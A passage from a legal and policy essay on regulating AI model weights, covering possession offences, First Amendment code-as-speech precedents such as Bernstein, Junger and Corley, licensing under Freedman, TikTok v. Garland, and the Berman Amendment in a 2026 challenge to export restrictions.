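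People who upload models are easier to deter than people who only keep them. An uploader often wants credit and has to make the file visible to strangers, which is why the record companies could find sharers more easily than downloaders. Defense Distributed obeyed New Jersey because its identity was public. An anonymous uploader abroad would have much less to fear.

The threat of prison is weakest against a person who plans to kill many people. Someone prepared to risk death or life in prison is unlikely to be deterred by another five years for possessing a banned model. A possession offence helps in such a case only if the police have already found the person through a tip or a suspicious purchase. It may then let them make an arrest before the attack.

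Models without safeguards are harder to judge. A law could define them fairly narrowly. Some of the people who want them are criminals, but many others use them to write violent fiction, study how models behave or investigate cyberattacks, as Hugging Face's staff did with GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused to help. If thousands of harmless people want the same file as a few dangerous ones, the police learn very little about someone by finding it on their computer. A law could require proof that the person meant to use the model for a crime. This would protect novelists and security workers, but the police would then need evidence of intent as well as the file.

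## Free-speech limits on controlling model files

An American prosecuted for posting or keeping an AI model could argue that the First Amendment protects the file. The amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech, or of the press", and courts apply it to films, video games and some computer programs. A cloud company forced to stop running the same model for customers could also make this argument, but would probably find it harder to win.

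Courts treat a rule against publishing something differently from a rule about how a business operates. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that free-speech law did not prevent New York from closing an adult bookshop used for prostitution. The closure would also stop book sales, but the books were not the reason for it. A company that hosts model weights is in a similar position if officials object to the security of its service. A rule against posting weights prohibits publication itself, so it matters much more whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether even ordinary computer code counts as speech, and the closest precedents come from lower courts.

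### The computer-code cases

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

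The majority also found that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust prior restraints because an official can suppress a work before the public can judge it. The encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not provide for review by a judge.

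The *Bernstein* opinion, often cited as proof that code is speech, is not binding. The court withdrew it a few months after issuing it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger group never ruled. A trial judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The opinion also covered only source code, and the majority said that much software is surely not expressive.

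In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It added that the government may still regulate what code does if the rule passes intermediate scrutiny, which means the rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict substantially more speech than it needs to. The court sent the question of whether the encryption rules passed this test back to the trial court because the government had just changed the rules.

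The government's best precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans such tools. The appeals court in New York accepted that computer programs can be speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The court held that Congress could restrict the program's function, since someone could use it to unlock a film without reading the code. Corley did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and the decision remains law in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. DeCSS stayed on many other websites, and protesters printed it on T-shirts.

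A court that followed *Corley* could therefore accept that model weights are partly expressive and still uphold a rule aimed at their function. The appeals court that ruled on Defense Distributed's gun files in February 2026 was stricter with the publisher and required facts showing that the particular code was expressive.

### Whether weights are speech

Weights are much harder to read than source code. Reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at one per second would take about 89,000 years and teach the reader almost nothing. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) builds on this difference, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine.

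People need a machine to make sense of the file, but that can't settle whether it is speech. A vinyl record needs a machine too, and a ban on selling a protest album would plainly restrict speech. The better objection to treating the file as speech is that a record holds a song somebody chose to record, whereas it is hard to say what message Moonshot put into K3. The law professor Peter Salib makes this point about a model's answers. He thinks they are no more the developer's speech than a child's words are her parents', because systems like ChatGPT can produce countless opinions that neither their makers nor their users ever had.

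An essay in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they make them from, although it admits this is contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means that works. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) defends the related claim that AI output is speech, not conduct. He thinks the alternative, letting the government determine what answers an AI can give, is clearly worse. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits restrictions on both using and publishing open models.

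Researchers can also learn from weights. They need the file to study, using software, how a model represents facts or where its faults are. In 2011, in a case about pharmacies' sales of prescription records, the Supreme Court treated creating and passing on information as speech. A developer could argue that publishing weights is speech for the same reason. This argument is stronger for a laboratory that shares weights for study than for a company that releases them so customers can automate their invoices.

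The functional view seems stronger for the file itself, but it does not leave the government free to ban any model. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though ink itself expresses nothing. Salib likewise thinks the First Amendment applies, though less strictly, to tools that help people speak or listen. Millions of people use models to write and find information, so a court would probably want the government to justify banning a popular one.

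The government's reason for the rule would matter greatly. If Congress banned Chinese models because they repeat the Communist Party's account of Tiananmen Square, it would be restricting them for their opinions, and courts would probably apply strict scrutiny. Another Lawfare essay defends rules that restrict weights for the dangerous capabilities they enable, and notes that courts have repeatedly upheld such rules even for source code.

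That argument works best for a model that breaks into computers by itself, because the model then acts on a machine as DeCSS did. It is weaker for a model that explains how to make poliovirus, where the danger comes from what a person learns by reading the output. The *Lawfare* essay's response is that AI output is generally not protected human expression. If courts disagree, the government would have to defend a rule on biological instructions as a restriction on information, although preventing a pandemic is about as compelling an interest as it could have.

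### Vagle's proposal for licences

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, a question Congress could wait years to have answered. He argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whatever the answer.

The Supreme Court set out such protections for films in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. The Court held that a censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must also prove that the film is not protected speech, and the judge must rule promptly. In a 1971 case about photographs seized by customs officers, the Court allowed the government 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 days to finish them.

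If Congress applied the same limits to models, an agency might have two weeks to test the weights of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 before it had to approve the release or bring its evidence to a judge. Two weeks is short but perhaps feasible, since CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week. The statute would also need a definite standard for refusing a release, such as a measured ability to help with a biological attack. A standard of "national security" alone would give officials the kind of discretion the *Bernstein* majority rejected.

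These protections are riskier for AI models than they were for films, because an agency that missed a deadline could let out a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Judges would also have to weigh technical and perhaps secret evidence very quickly. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to submit models well before release, though a long compulsory wait would itself look like a prior restraint.

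Existing export law would be a poor basis for such licences. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims. If the Commerce Department simply required an export licence before anyone posted weights, a publisher could raise almost the same objections as Bernstein.

### What *TikTok v. Garland* allows

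The Supreme Court's most recent decision on foreign-owned technology, *TikTok v. Garland*, helps the government, but less than it may seem to. On 17 January 2025, all nine justices upheld the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok. In commentary on the July 2026 debate, Masnick compared the talk of banning Chinese models to the campaign against TikTok.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech enough for the First Amendment to apply. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government was concerned that China could make ByteDance hand over American users' data, a reason unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The justices thought Congress would have passed the law for this reason alone, so they did not need to rely on the government's other reason, that China might secretly change which videos people saw. They stressed that the decision was narrow and that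 a law against a different speaker would need its own analysis.

The reasoning fits DeepSeek's own chat service quite well, because users send their questions to a Chinese company that must obey Chinese law. It fits poorly when Kimi K3 runs on a server in Virginia, because Moonshot receives none of the customers' data there. The government would need evidence for another justification, such as hidden faults in the code that the model writes. ByteDance could also comply by selling TikTok to an owner outside China's control. Moonshot has no comparable option, because selling the company would not affect the weights that people already have.

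Moonshot itself would have little basis for a free-speech challenge, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American hosts, repositories and readers do have those rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. It ruled that the requirement burdened Americans' right to receive information. If a court accepted that model weights are information, a ban on downloading a Chinese model would burden that right far more than the reply card did.

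The decision offers even less support for stopping Meta from publishing a model. Meta is an American company with its own speech rights, and no foreign government controls it. Officials would have to justify such a rule based on the danger of the model itself.

### The Legion suit and the Berman Amendment

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology startup, tested some of these questions in court when it sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, soon after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The Next Web (2026) calls the company American and reports that it asked a judge to vacate the order. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) calls it Canadian and reports that it wanted its access back during the case to keep its business from being destroyed. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said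 in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform".

Legion argued that the order went beyond export-control law. Legion also relied on the Berman Amendment, the exception for "informational materials" in the emergency-powers law IEEPA. Congress added the exception in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries. It covers materials such as publications, films, photographs, compact discs and artworks, in any format. It does not protect some items that the government controls for export to prevent terrorism or weapons proliferation.

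Harvard Law Review says Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials. But it points out that the amendment limits IEEPA, while the order on Anthropic rested on a different statute with no such limit. Legion's argument was therefore a weak challenge to that order, even if Fable's answers count as informational materials, as a magazine does.

The amendment would be a more serious obstacle to a ban on Chinese models, because both the ICTS rules and Treasury sanctions rest on IEEPA. The Treasury has traditionally limited the exception to materials that already exist. A published weight file exists before anyone downloads it, whereas a chatbot generates its answer only after the customer asks a question. A person who downloads Kimi K3 may therefore have a better claim to the exception than a customer of Moonshot's hosted service.

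The government relied on the exception in a recent case about sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) argued that a ban on providing services to the prosecutor covered speech that Congress had barred the President from restricting. *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cited the same exception as a reason to think that the sanctions would not restrict the plaintiffs at all. That makes it harder for the government to dismiss the exception as unimportant, though it does not establish whether weights qualify.

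Legion's suit seems to have produced no ruling on any of this. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the order a week after the company sued. Legion then no longer needed the emergency help it had requested, but it could have argued that the dispute was not over because Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. It is unclear whether the company pursued the case.

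### Which rules would survive in court

The government has the most freedom when it decides what to buy. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had excluded Claude from its supply chain to punish the company's speech. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company. But Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused to allow "all lawful uses" of its models, so the majority concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

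The third judge did not decide the free-speech question because she thought Congress had not authorised the exclusion. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Even if Anthropic wins, an order like the one that removed DeepSeek from federal offices would be fairly safe, since it leaves everyone else free to publish and use the model.

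A requirement that every host meet a security standard resembles ordinary business regulation, and the government can cite *TikTok v. Garland* to defend a rule limited to companies under a foreign adversary's control. An order to drop one named model is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, particularly if officials have criticised the model's political answers. Congress would also do better to pass a statute than to leave regulation to the President, because the Berman Amendment would not block a new law.

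Requiring a licence before publication is legally riskier, since it would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech. The requirement would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge if it covered only a few very capable models and included the protections that *Freedman* requires. Letting officials refuse a licence for any reason, with no deadline, would be an unwise risk even for a government that expects courts to rule that weights are not speech.

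Bans on possession are the hardest to defend for a general-purpose model. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, although it could punish people for selling them. The Court made an exception in 1990 for images of child sexual abuse, partly because banning possession helps to destroy the market for them. A narrow offence covering models built to make such images might fit that exception, at least where the images show real children, but an offence of possessing Qwen would not. If courts decided that weights are merely functional, *Stanley* would matter much less, but police would still need lawful grounds to search a home for the file.

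The law differs in other countries. The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess an image generator made to create child sexual abuse images. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, senior courts can only declare an Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as national security and preventing crime. If Parliament banned possession of a general-purpose model and a court declared the ban incompatible with the convention, the ban would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.
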